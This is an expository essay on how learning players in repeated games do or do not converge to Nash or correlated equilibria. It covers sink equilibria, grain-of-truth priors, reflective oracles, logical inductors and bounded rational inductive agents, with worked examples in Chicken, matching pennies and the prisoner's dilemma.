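The general conjecture remains open. The proofs for the first two families work by querying the rule at a few points and using the answers to solve a hard problem. Biggar and colleagues show that this method can't settle the general case if P and PPAD differ. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a continuous version of the rule in Nash's existence proof, and anyone can compute that step without help. The adversary can then describe a convergent rule that agrees with all of those answers.

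### Sink equilibria

If learning doesn't lead to Nash equilibrium, perhaps theorists should describe where it does lead. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed using a *preference graph*, whose nodes are the pure action profiles. An arrow connects two profiles that differ in one player's action, and points to the one that player prefers. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of profiles where you can follow arrows from any profile to any other, but no arrow leads out of the set.

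In Chicken, arrows lead from mutual swerving and from the crash to the two profiles in which only one driver swerves. Those two profiles are the sink equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium is not one of them. In matching pennies, the arrows run in a circle through all four profiles, which together form a single sink equilibrium.

A more informative example is rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and −1 to both players for a draw. (This is a variant of a game that Lloyd Shapley used to show that learning can cycle.) Every draw has arrows leading out and none leading in. The other six profiles form a circle, because whoever has just lost switches to the action that beats the winner's. If the players spend equal time on each of the six, they average 1/2, compared with 0 in the Nash equilibrium in which both choose evenly among the three actions. The record of their play is then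 also a correlated equilibrium, although they keep switching actions.

Under the replicator dynamic, in which actions spread when they earn more than average, every *attractor* of learning (a smallest region that draws in all nearby play) contains a sink equilibrium. But Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, refuted the conjecture that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one, even for two players. In their counterexamples, a sink equilibrium contains a profile that both players would like to leave. If both start to leave at once, play can escape to a mixed equilibrium outside the sink's region. They also proved that each sink equilibrium does correspond to an attractor in two-player games without this pattern or a weaker form of it, which include all zero-sum games.

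They also studied *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses a best response to how often the other has played each action. Under fictitious play, every sink equilibrium contains an attractor, though the attractor may be smaller than the sink equilibrium. Some attractors lie entirely outside the sink equilibria.

A computer can find the sink equilibria quickly from a payoff table, which is an advantage over Nash equilibrium. But with fifty players the graph has more than $10^{15}$ points. The prediction can also be very weak, and in matching pennies it excludes nothing. The arrows ignore the size of the payoffs, so the graph stays the same when the amount Goeree and Holt's Row players can win rises from 80 cents to 320, even though that change led almost all of them to choose Top. I think sink equilibria are more useful for showing where play can go than as a replacement for equilibrium.

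### What low regret misses

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium by learning, without any of them computing it or knowing about it. Only someone with the full record of play and everyone's payoffs could check that they had reached one. The players have to repeat the same game long enough, so the result is of little use for a single auction or a market whose conditions change every month.

Regret also takes the other players' past actions as given. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player cooperated, they would have earned 1 more by defecting if the opponent's actions had stayed the same. Players with vanishing regret therefore defect almost all the time and average about 1. They could average 3 if both played grim trigger, because each player's future actions would then depend on what the other does now.

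Swap regret also doesn't measure what a player could gain by noticing patterns over time. Suppose play in matching pennies repeats a cycle in which Row shows heads, heads, tails, tails and Column shows heads, tails, tails, heads. Each profile makes up a quarter of the record, so the record is an exact correlated equilibrium and neither player has any swap regret. Yet Row wins only half the rounds and could win them all by predicting Column's next move.

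## Can players predict opponents as complex as themselves?

A player can exploit an opponent that repeats a four-round cycle once it notices the pattern. Prediction is harder when the opponent is also looking for patterns, because each player's next move depends on what it expects the other to expect.

### Why simulation fails

Suppose Row and Column are programs with unlimited running time, and each can read the other's code. Row could run Column's program to predict its move. But if Column's program also starts by running Row's, Row simulates Column simulating Row, and so on, and neither ever acts.

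No program that always finishes can play a best response to every opponent in matching pennies, even when it is given the opponent's code. Suppose a program R could, and that R wins if the coins match. We can then write an opponent D that runs R on D's own code and shows the other side. (A standard construction lets a program obtain its own code.) If R shows heads, D shows tails, so R would have won by showing tails and heads was not a best response.

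R cannot solve this problem by randomizing. D can estimate R's probability of showing heads to within 0.1 and show whichever side R seems less likely to show. R then wins at most 60% of the time, although its best response, showing the same side as D, would always win. D is easy to beat, unlike the repeated-game strategies to which no program can best-respond, but no single program finds a best response to every opponent.

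R also can't reliably best-respond to a copy of itself. If a deterministic program could do this in both roles of matching pennies, the two choices would form a pure equilibrium, but the game has none.

The economist Ken Binmore gave an argument of this kind in 1987, and Luca Anderlini and David Canning developed it in 1990 and 1992. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote Binmore's version, in which a machine can predict its opponent perfectly but cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". They add that more computing power does not help, because a machine with a device that decides whether ordinary programs stop can predict those programs but not, in general, an opponent with the same device.

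### Learning to predict

In a repeated game, players could learn to predict each other without reading each other's code. In a model Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993, each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. The player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

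Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, then for every ε, with probability 1, play closely resembles an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game from some round on. The players must know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions, but they don't need to know the others' payoffs.

A very small grain of truth is enough for Row to learn to predict Column. Suppose Column's real strategy is deterministic and Row's prior gives it probability 1/1,000. That strategy was certain to produce Column's moves so far, so the prior probability of those moves is always at least 1/1,000. This probability is also the product of the probabilities Row gave to Column's actual move in each round. Row can therefore give Column's next move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most nine rounds, because ten such forecasts would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or less.

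*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a simple case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player uses either grim trigger or a variant that also plans to defect first in a particular round. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, the discount factor is 0.9, and Row thinks Column is using either ordinary grim trigger or the variant that defects first in round 10. Row does best to cooperate until Column defects, unless it thinks the variant is more than about 90% likely, in which case it should defect in round 9. Both of these responses are among the strategies described above, so two players with such beliefs can each give positive probability to what the other does. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

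The family is fragile. If we add tit for tat to it, the best response to some beliefs is no longer in the family.

### Priors that leave out the real opponent

Matching pennies shows how a reasonable prior can fail. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses the same biased coin every round, and initially considers every bias equally likely. If Column has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds, Row puts the chance of heads next time at 7/12, and its best response is to show heads for certain. Column reasons in the same way, so it expects a coin toss from Row even though Row's move is already determined. Neither player uses a fixed biased coin, so the players' priors don't contain a grain of truth.

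*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an obvious remedy, adding each player's real strategy to the other's prior, starts a loop. The addition changes Row's beliefs and so may change Row's best response. Column's prior must then include any new response, which may change Column's best response in turn. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the set.

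Nachbar showed in 1997 how hard such a set is to find. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs meet a condition on their diversity, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this into a conflict between three requirements. Roughly, they are as follows:

- **Learnability.** Each player can learn to predict any strategy in the other's set.
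- **Diversity.** A set that contains a strategy also contains simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a nearly best response to that player's beliefs.

Matching pennies with deterministic strategies illustrates the conflict. Suppose Row's best response to its beliefs is a strategy B in Row's set. By diversity, Column's set should contain a strategy that works out B's next move and shows the other side. By learnability, Row must learn to predict this strategy if Column uses it, and would then start to win. But Column's strategy beats B in every round, so B can't be Row's best response.

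Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies in the set, not every strategy in it. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players want to make matching choices.

### Private payoffs

Nachbar's theorem assumes limits on what players believe. In 2001 Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a theorem that allows any beliefs and any method of learning. Its players know their own payoffs but not each other's exact payoffs. In matching pennies, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution that everyone knows, is added to each payoff before the first round. The payoffs then stay fixed.

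Suppose first that players care only about the current round. If Row is certain to show heads and Column predicts this, Column shows tails. But if Row predicts that, Row shows tails too, which makes Column's forecast wrong. Both players' forecasts can therefore be accurate only if someone randomises. A player who maximises exactly randomises only when heads and tails have the same expected payoff.

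A player's forecast almost never makes it exactly indifferent. For example, suppose Row gets $\sqrt2$ for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. Row is indifferent only if it forecasts that Column will play heads with probability exactly $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.414. The rule above produces only ratios of whole numbers, so it never gives this forecast. Any other rule also gives one forecast for each possible record of play, and there are only countably many records, so the probability that the random payoffs make a player indifferent after any of them is zero.

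James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Players who care about later rounds are harder to analyse, because they might signal to each other or follow complicated conditional plans. Foster and Young proved that if such players did learn to predict each other, both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Randomising like this is optimal only for a set of payoffs that has probability zero. So, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

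The frequencies of heads and tails may still approach their equilibrium values, as they do under fictitious play. Play would then look like equilibrium to an observer, even though the players kept forecasting the next round wrongly.

The theorem depends on exact maximisation. If the random amounts are small and both players toss fair coins, their forecasts can be perfect and neither can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Foster and Young's players can't keep tossing fair coins, because each would take any gain, however small.

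### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and her co-authors give players a hypothetical device that can predict programs that use the device themselves. An oracle, in computer science, is a device that answers questions in a single step. Theirs takes a machine $M$ and a fraction $p$, and answers the question "Does $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The machine may toss coins and may also consult the oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow three rules:

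- If the probability is above $p$, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is below $p$, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a liar machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the liar would always do the opposite. The only frequency that works is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The liar then outputs 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to randomise.

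In matching pennies, Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. Suppose Row's program queries the oracle about a machine that runs Column's program once and outputs 1 if Column shows heads. Row shows heads if the answer is yes. Column's program queries the oracle about a machine that runs Row's program and outputs 1 if Row shows tails. Column shows heads if the answer is yes. The programs don't simulate each other endlessly, because each makes only one query and acts on the answer.

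Write $p$ for Row's probability of heads and $q$ for Column's:

1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes to Row, so $p$ would be 1. Row would then never show tails, the oracle would always answer no to Column, and $q$ would be 0.
2. If $q$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make $p$ equal to 0 and $q$ equal to 1.
3. So $q$ must be 1/2. The oracle must then be randomising its answer to Column, which it may do only if Row shows tails with probability 1/2.

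Both players therefore play the Nash equilibrium, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

In other games, players ask about a machine that compares payoffs. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are a player's payoffs from its two actions, the machine runs the other players' programs and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. A player with more than two actions compares them one pair at a time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in any finite game with two actions per player, the players' programs form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers these questions reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. The oracle draws each answer independently, so it can't correlate the players' actions the way a mediator does.

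The proof that a reflective oracle exists starts from two tables. One lists the probability that each machine outputs 1, and the other lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. A rule revises both tables. It changes an answer to a definite yes if the machine's listed probability is above the question's threshold, and to a definite no if it is below. It recalculates each machine's probability by following one step of the machine's run and looking up the probability listed for the position it reaches. Tables that the rule can leave unchanged describe a reflective oracle.

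The rule permits many revised tables, because any answer is allowed at the threshold. Brouwer's theorem covers only rules that give a single table, so the proof uses a version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows many. The version must work in infinitely many dimensions because there are infinitely many machines. Like Nash's existence proof, the proof gives no method for finding the fixed point.

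### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and his co-authors used reflective oracles to build the kind of strategy set that Kalai and Lehrer's players need. The set contains every strategy that some program with access to a given oracle can carry out, including every strategy that an ordinary program can play.

The set must also contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies an opponent uses, and the oracle removes two obstacles to this. The first is that a list of all programs includes some that never produce a move, and no ordinary program can remove them all. The oracle assigns the missing probability to actual moves, so every program on the list defines a strategy. A player can then use a weighted mixture of the whole list as its prior, and a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts.

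The second obstacle is comparing actions. An ordinary program can calculate two expected payoffs ever more accurately, but if they are exactly equal, it may never detect this and so never choose. A player with the oracle asks it one question about a machine like the one above. If the payoffs are equal, either answer leads to a best response. The set therefore also contains a best response to the mixture.

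Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the link to Kalai and Lehrer in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They proved that players in any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs come to play nearly a Nash equilibrium if they use such a mixture as their prior for each opponent and always best-respond. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

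This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, which assumes that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and his co-authors describe a randomised strategy with no such counterpart. It numbers the programs and, in round $t$, uses the oracle to find which move program $t$ is more likely to make, then makes the other. Every deterministic strategy in the set comes from some program on the list, so in that program's round it makes a move that the randomised strategy never makes.

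The result applies only to games with computable payoffs, so it also does not conflict with Foster and Young's theorem. That theorem assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, which almost never produces a computable number because there are only countably many of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's influence on programs that never finish can make two actions exactly equal in value. The oracle can therefore make players indifferent between actions, as Foster and Young's players are not. Computable payoffs are a doubtful model of real players' payoffs, because nobody can measure a payoff precisely enough to tell whether it is a computable number.

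### When the players don't know the game

Players who don't know the rules or their payoffs can keep using poor strategies even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. Row keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Column always shows heads. Row wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads. Column wins one third and could double that by always showing tails. Under their priors, any change would almost certainly lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither player tries one, and neither learns that this belief is wrong.

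In Thompson sampling, a player experiments by drawing one hypothesis at random according to the player's current probabilities, acting for a while as if it were true, and then drawing again. Leike and his co-authors proved that if all the players use Thompson sampling over the oracle's set of possible environments, then in any computable game and for every ε, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1. The game need not have repeated rounds, and the players need not know at the start that they have opponents.

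This equilibrium is weaker than one in which players respond well after every possible history. Here, players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made.

### Predicting oneself

In all these models, a player is uncertain about its opponents but treats its own move as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* players, who also predict their own moves. Each of a player's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the player, so its own move can be evidence about what others will do.

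This matters most when a player faces a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Row believes that its twin will make the same choice as Row with probability $r$, whichever choice Row makes. Row's expected payoff is then $3r$ from cooperating and $r+4(1-r)=4-3r$ from defecting, so cooperating is better if $r$ is above 2/3. But in a Nash equilibrium, Row treats its twin's choice as fixed, so defecting is always better by 1.

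The two answers come from different theories of rational choice. Under *evidential decision theory*, a player should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while under *causal decision theory*, a player should consider only what the action would cause. Meulemans and his co-authors defend the evidential answer for players who are part of the world they predict. A causal theorist would object that the twin has already made its choice, or is making it separately, so Row's choice cannot affect it.

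In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response according to that player's own beliefs about the universe, including any link between its own behaviour and others'. If embedded players' priors contain a grain of truth, their play provably converges to an ε-version of this equilibrium. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the beliefs must reflect the players' true similarities, and convergence requires further conditions.

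In the twin's dilemma, players who always cooperate never see what their twins would do if they themselves defected. Accurate forecasts of actual play are therefore compatible with many beliefs about defection, and whether the players keep cooperating may depend on their priors.

Meulemans and his co-authors use a prior that gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives non-negligible probability to other players resembling oneself.

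The *Reflective Universal Inductor* is a method of prediction whose hypotheses include every computable universe, as well as universes in which other players use the same method. It has been proved to exist, and it gives embedded players the grain of truth they need without a reflective oracle.

### Has the oracle already chosen the equilibrium?

A player with a reflective oracle does very little work in a game like matching pennies, because the oracle has already done the difficult part, finding everyone's equilibrium strategies. The player only asks the oracle a question whose answer depends on those strategies.

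A reflective oracle also selects which equilibrium the players reach. In Chicken, one reflective oracle leads Row to dare and Column to swerve, and another does the reverse. If Row consults the first and Column the second, both dare and both get 0, even though each oracle is consistent. The players avoid this only if they share an oracle. Wyeth and his co-authors call this assumption critical but hard to justify, though they suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The same question applies to the Reflective Universal Inductor, because its guarantee covers opponents who use that same inductor.

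Computing the oracle's answers can be as hard as computing an equilibrium. In a game with many players and two actions each, the answers to one question per player are enough to determine a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find even approximately. Conversely, Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that any method for finding Nash equilibria can be used to compute the oracle's answers for a finite set of machines that consult it only about each other, and only a limited number of times. For example, the liar machine can be translated into a three-player game.

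The main reply to this objection is that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle. Leike and his co-authors proved that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer so that the guesses approach the right one, though nobody can tell how close they are. For example, to guess whether another program will ever stop, a program can answer "no" until the other one stops, then change to "yes". Its guess is always right eventually, but while it is still "no", nobody knows whether it will change.

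The program for the oracle searches through partial lists of answers. At stage $k$ it gives approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the machines for $k$ steps, and checks whether the results contradict the answers. If they don't, it tries to extend the list to the next question with more precision. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. For example, the program may keep the guess that the liar always outputs 1 for the first few stages, but it rejects that guess once it has run the liar long enough to get a 0. Each stage has finitely many possible lists and a correct oracle exists, so each part of the list eventually stops changing.

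Players who all use this search share an oracle without a supernatural device. They still have to agree on details such as the order of the questions and which answers to try first, and in Chicken those details could determine who dares. The search therefore makes the choice of equilibrium explicit, but doesn't explain why independent players would make the same choice.

The search for the oracle's answers also gives the players no way to know when to act. If a program could calculate the oracle's answer to any question to within 1/3, a machine could calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite, as in the diagonal argument. So no program can calculate in advance how long the search will take to get that close. The convergence theorems describe strategies that use the final answers, but a player who has to move in round 10 has only its current guesses. Two drivers who stop the same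 search at different times may have different answers, and as a result both may dare.

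## What do players converge to when they must guess the results of computations?

A driver who stops searching for an oracle's answers must act on its current guesses. The convergence theorems for reflective oracles don't cover such guesses, although some are clearly better than others. Two theories set standards for guessing the results of unfinished computations, and both have implications for how people or programs play when they respond to their guesses.

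### Uncertainty about a known program

Suppose Row has read Column's program for repeated Chicken. In round $t$, Column swerves unless the $10^t$th decimal digit of π is 7, 8 or 9. By round 30, calculating that digit would take far too long on any computer. Row then faces *logical uncertainty*, which means Row has all the evidence about Column but doesn't know the result of a calculation.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digits. If a digit is a 4, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability make it at least as likely as 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian is therefore already certain of every digit. A sensible player with limited time would put the chance that Column swerves at 70%. Row's expected payoff is then 4.9 from daring and 4.8 from swerving, so Row dares. If Row could compute the digits, Row would always do the opposite of Column and average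 5.5.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a general standard for such guesses, based on a market. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for each statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover publishes proofs over time. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices, and each must choose its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

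A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the possibilities that the published proofs have not ruled out, its losses stay within some limit but its gains do not. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and its proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks \$4.50 before the proof appears and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor must therefore raise that price. More generally, it must learn any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. If no efficient method predicts the digits in Column's program, the inductor's price for "Column swerves in round $t$" approaches 70 cents.

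Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices. It combines more and more traders into one, and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader would buy and sell almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a trader could buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. The criterion therefore covers only traders whose orders change continuously with prices, for which Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

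*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a player who is still looking for a proof could use a logical inductor to estimate the probability that an opponent will cooperate. The player can then respond to the current estimate instead of waiting for the proof.

### From prices to correlated equilibrium

An Alignment Forum post, *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, argues that logical inductors of similar strength reach correlated equilibrium in a repeated game. It adapts Foster and Vohra's proof about calibrated forecasts. Each player's inductor assigns a probability to every joint outcome of the day's round, and the player takes the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. The players also explore, trying every action infinitely often but on a shrinking fraction of days, so that they keep learning each action's payoff.

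In Chicken, the argument for Row goes as follows:

1. Sort the days into finitely many groups, so that the prices are nearly the same on all the days in a group.
2. Logical inductors are calibrated, so in each group the outcomes occur about as often as the prices implied.
3. If a group's prices make swerving the worse action, Row almost never swerves on those days, except to explore.
4. Now collect all the days when Row swerved. On nearly all of them, Row's forecast made swerving a best response. As in Foster and Vohra's proof, Column's actual play on those days is close to an average of the forecasts, so swerving is a best response to it too.

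For example, suppose Row swerved on 100 days when it estimated a 20% chance that Column would swerve, and on 300 days when it estimated a 60% chance. Column therefore swerved on about 200 of those 400 days. Swerving earned Row about 4 per day on average, and daring would have earned about 3.5, so Row would not have gained by replacing those swerves with dares. The same reasoning applies to Row's dares and to both of Column's actions, so the long-run record is a correlated equilibrium.

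The second step needs some care because the post follows the record along a sequence of dates on which play converges, and the prices might not look calibrated on those dates. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an inductor keeps pricing statements at about 80%, then about 80% of them are true in the long run, provided that this proportion settles down. If it never does, their theorem guarantees only that it returns to about 80% again and again. Another of their theorems removes this exception if an efficient program can work out each result before the next prediction is due. Something similar may hold for players who watch every round, but the post doesn't prove it.

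### When a player's own move is evidence

The argument also assumes that a player's own move doesn't change its forecast of the others' moves. Row's inductor assigns probabilities to joint outcomes, so it can give one forecast of Column if Row swerves and another if Row dares. Row then compares the payoff from swerving under the first forecast with the payoff from daring under the second. Correlated equilibrium instead depends on what Row would gain by daring while Column's play stayed the same. The two comparisons agree only if the forecasts are the same.

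Similar strength doesn't guarantee this. Suppose both drivers run the same program with the same exploration schedule. They always make the same move, so each learns that swerving earns 6 and daring earns 0, and both swerve almost every day. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because either driver would gain 1 by daring while the other swerved. A commenter on the post asked for a proof that the assumption holds in some non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, and the post gives none.

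The post's counterexample is a version of matching pennies. Row gets 1 if the coins differ, 0.1 if both show heads and 0 if both show tails. Column gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Column has much more computing power than Row, so it can work out which side Row's prices favour, but not when Row will explore.

While Row's prices favour heads, Column also shows heads, and Row gets 0.1. Sometimes Row explores by showing tails, which Column doesn't expect, and wins 1. After enough of these wins, tails looks better than heads, so Row chooses tails on an ordinary day. Column predicts this and shows tails too, so Row gets 0. Row's average from tails therefore settles at about 0.1, with one win for every nine losses. As Row explores less and less often, it also shows tails less often, and in the limit both players show heads on almost every day.

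That outcome is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium, since Row would get 1 by showing tails against Column's heads. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, Row tosses a fair coin and averages about 0.53. Row's forecasts are still accurate. Column always shows heads when Row does, and shows tails 90% of the time when Row shows tails. Row can't get the payoff of 1 by switching to tails on an ordinary day, because that makes Column choose tails as well.

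Row could earn at least 0.5 a day on average by choosing its action with a coin flip that Column couldn't predict. But each day Row picks whichever action has the higher expected payoff, so it randomises only on the rare days when it explores.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes another way to lose to a predictor. An agent that can take \$5 or \$10 learns to take the \$10 almost every time, so it misses a much larger reward that it would get if it were predicted to take the \$5.

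### Taking turns in Chicken

The post also sketches how two inductors could reach a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a trader in Row's market has a large starting budget and pushes down the expected payoff of swerving, but only on even-numbered days. Row then dares on those days. A similar trader in Column's market makes Column dare on odd-numbered days. Each driver learns the other's pattern and swerves on the days when the other dares.

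Row gets 7 on even days and 2 on odd days, and Column gets the reverse, so each averages 4.5. The habit could continue after the traders have exhausted their budgets. If Row dares on an odd day as an experiment, it crashes and gets 0 instead of 2, which confirms that it should swerve.

The post notes that this is unproven. If it does happen, the traders' initial budgets determine which correlated equilibrium the drivers reach. Their average payoff of 4.5 is below the 4.67 of the mixed Nash equilibrium and well below the 5.25 that a mediator could arrange. If the traders in both markets had favoured daring on even days, the drivers would at first have crashed on every even day.

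The drivers who take turns play a Nash equilibrium each day, but their long-run record is not one, because their actions in it are correlated. This fits a result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). It shows that players who predict only the others' next actions and best-respond one round at a time eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game along the path of actual play.

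### Agents that test promises

In all these arguments, players need forecasts of what would happen if they acted differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids such forecasts by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

They motivate this with an *adversarial offer*. An agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a box that contains 1 if the agent's own program takes the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes the 0.5, it would have earned 0.5 more from the box. If it takes the box, it gets nothing and would have earned 0.5 from the other option. Every deterministic agent therefore has a regret of 0.5 in every round, so none can achieve low regret. Taking the 0.5 is still plainly the better policy, because it earns 0.5 per round and taking the box earns nothing.

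In their theory, an agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *bounded rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** If $e_t$ is the agent's estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ its reward, the average of $e_t-r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is at most zero in the limit as $T$ grows.
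- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. It may do so infinitely often only if tests justify it. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. If the hypothesis promises $h_t$ in round $t$ and $M$ is the set of its tests, its record is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this record must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

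The hypothesis "take the certain option and expect 0.5" always predicts its reward correctly, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must also receive at least 0.5 on average. The box gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain option almost every time.

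To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round so it can eventually afford another test. In round $n$, the $i$th hypothesis might get $1/(n\,i^2)$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

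The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If they run in time proportional to $t^2$ in round $t$, the agent can run in time $t^2\log t$, or $\log t$ can be replaced by a factor that grows even more slowly. Some extra time is necessary because otherwise a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis and never test it. Two agents with equal computing power therefore can't each cover every hypothesis that is as complex as the other agent.

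### Which outcomes can two such agents reach?

When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each eventually averages at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a converse. If a distribution over outcomes, correlated or not, gives each player more than its maximin payoff, then for some pair of these agents, the long-run frequencies of their outcomes are as close to that distribution as we like.

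| Game | Maximin payoff | An outcome agents can approach |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | Both always cooperate and get 3 |
| Chicken | 2 | Both always swerve and get 6 |
| Matching pennies (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) | 0 | Row wins 99% of rounds |

None of these outcomes is a correlated equilibrium. In the inductor's game against a predictor, Row also ends up with its maximin payoff of 0.1, which it can guarantee by showing heads.

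The proof constructs the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents always estimate 2, and they share a source of randomness that no hypothesis can predict. (The theory scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but the argument is the same with the original payoffs.) In 90% of rounds they both cooperate. The rest are test rounds, divided equally among the four combinations of a player and an action to test. When one player tests an action, the other defects.

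Suppose the hypothesis is that Row should defect and will earn 4. Row tests it only when Column is also defecting, so Row earns 1 in each test, 3 less than predicted. The hypothesis's record therefore falls by 3 each time, which gives Row grounds to reject it. Each agent averages 2.85, more than its estimate of 2, so neither overestimates.

This resembles the folk theorem, but it doesn't rely on threats. These agents care only about the current round, and neither responds to the other's past moves. They cooperate because each hypothesis that recommends defection has a bad record.

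The folk theorem and the result of Oesterheld and colleagues also allow different outcomes. In matching pennies, threats can't hold a player's average payoff below 0.5 if it can toss a coin that the other player can't predict, so the folk theorem requires that each player average at least 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any average above 0.

### Is the set of outcomes too wide?

The theorem is a very weak prediction because it excludes only outcomes that give some player less than it could guarantee itself. The agents' cooperation also depends on a suspicious coincidence, since Row tests defection only when Column defects. If Row ran its tests at times unrelated to Column's moves, defecting would earn it about 3.8 on average, because Column cooperates in 92.5% of rounds. A hypothesis that recommended defection and promised 3.5 would then do better than it promised, so Row could no longer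 reject it while averaging 2.85.

But sometimes the players' moves are linked. If two identical agents always make the same move, cooperating earns 3 in every test and defecting earns 1. The tests therefore confirm the hypothesis "cooperate and expect 3", so both agents must learn to cooperate almost always. In such problems, these agents' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory. They would do worse under a definition that required them to treat the other player's move as fixed.

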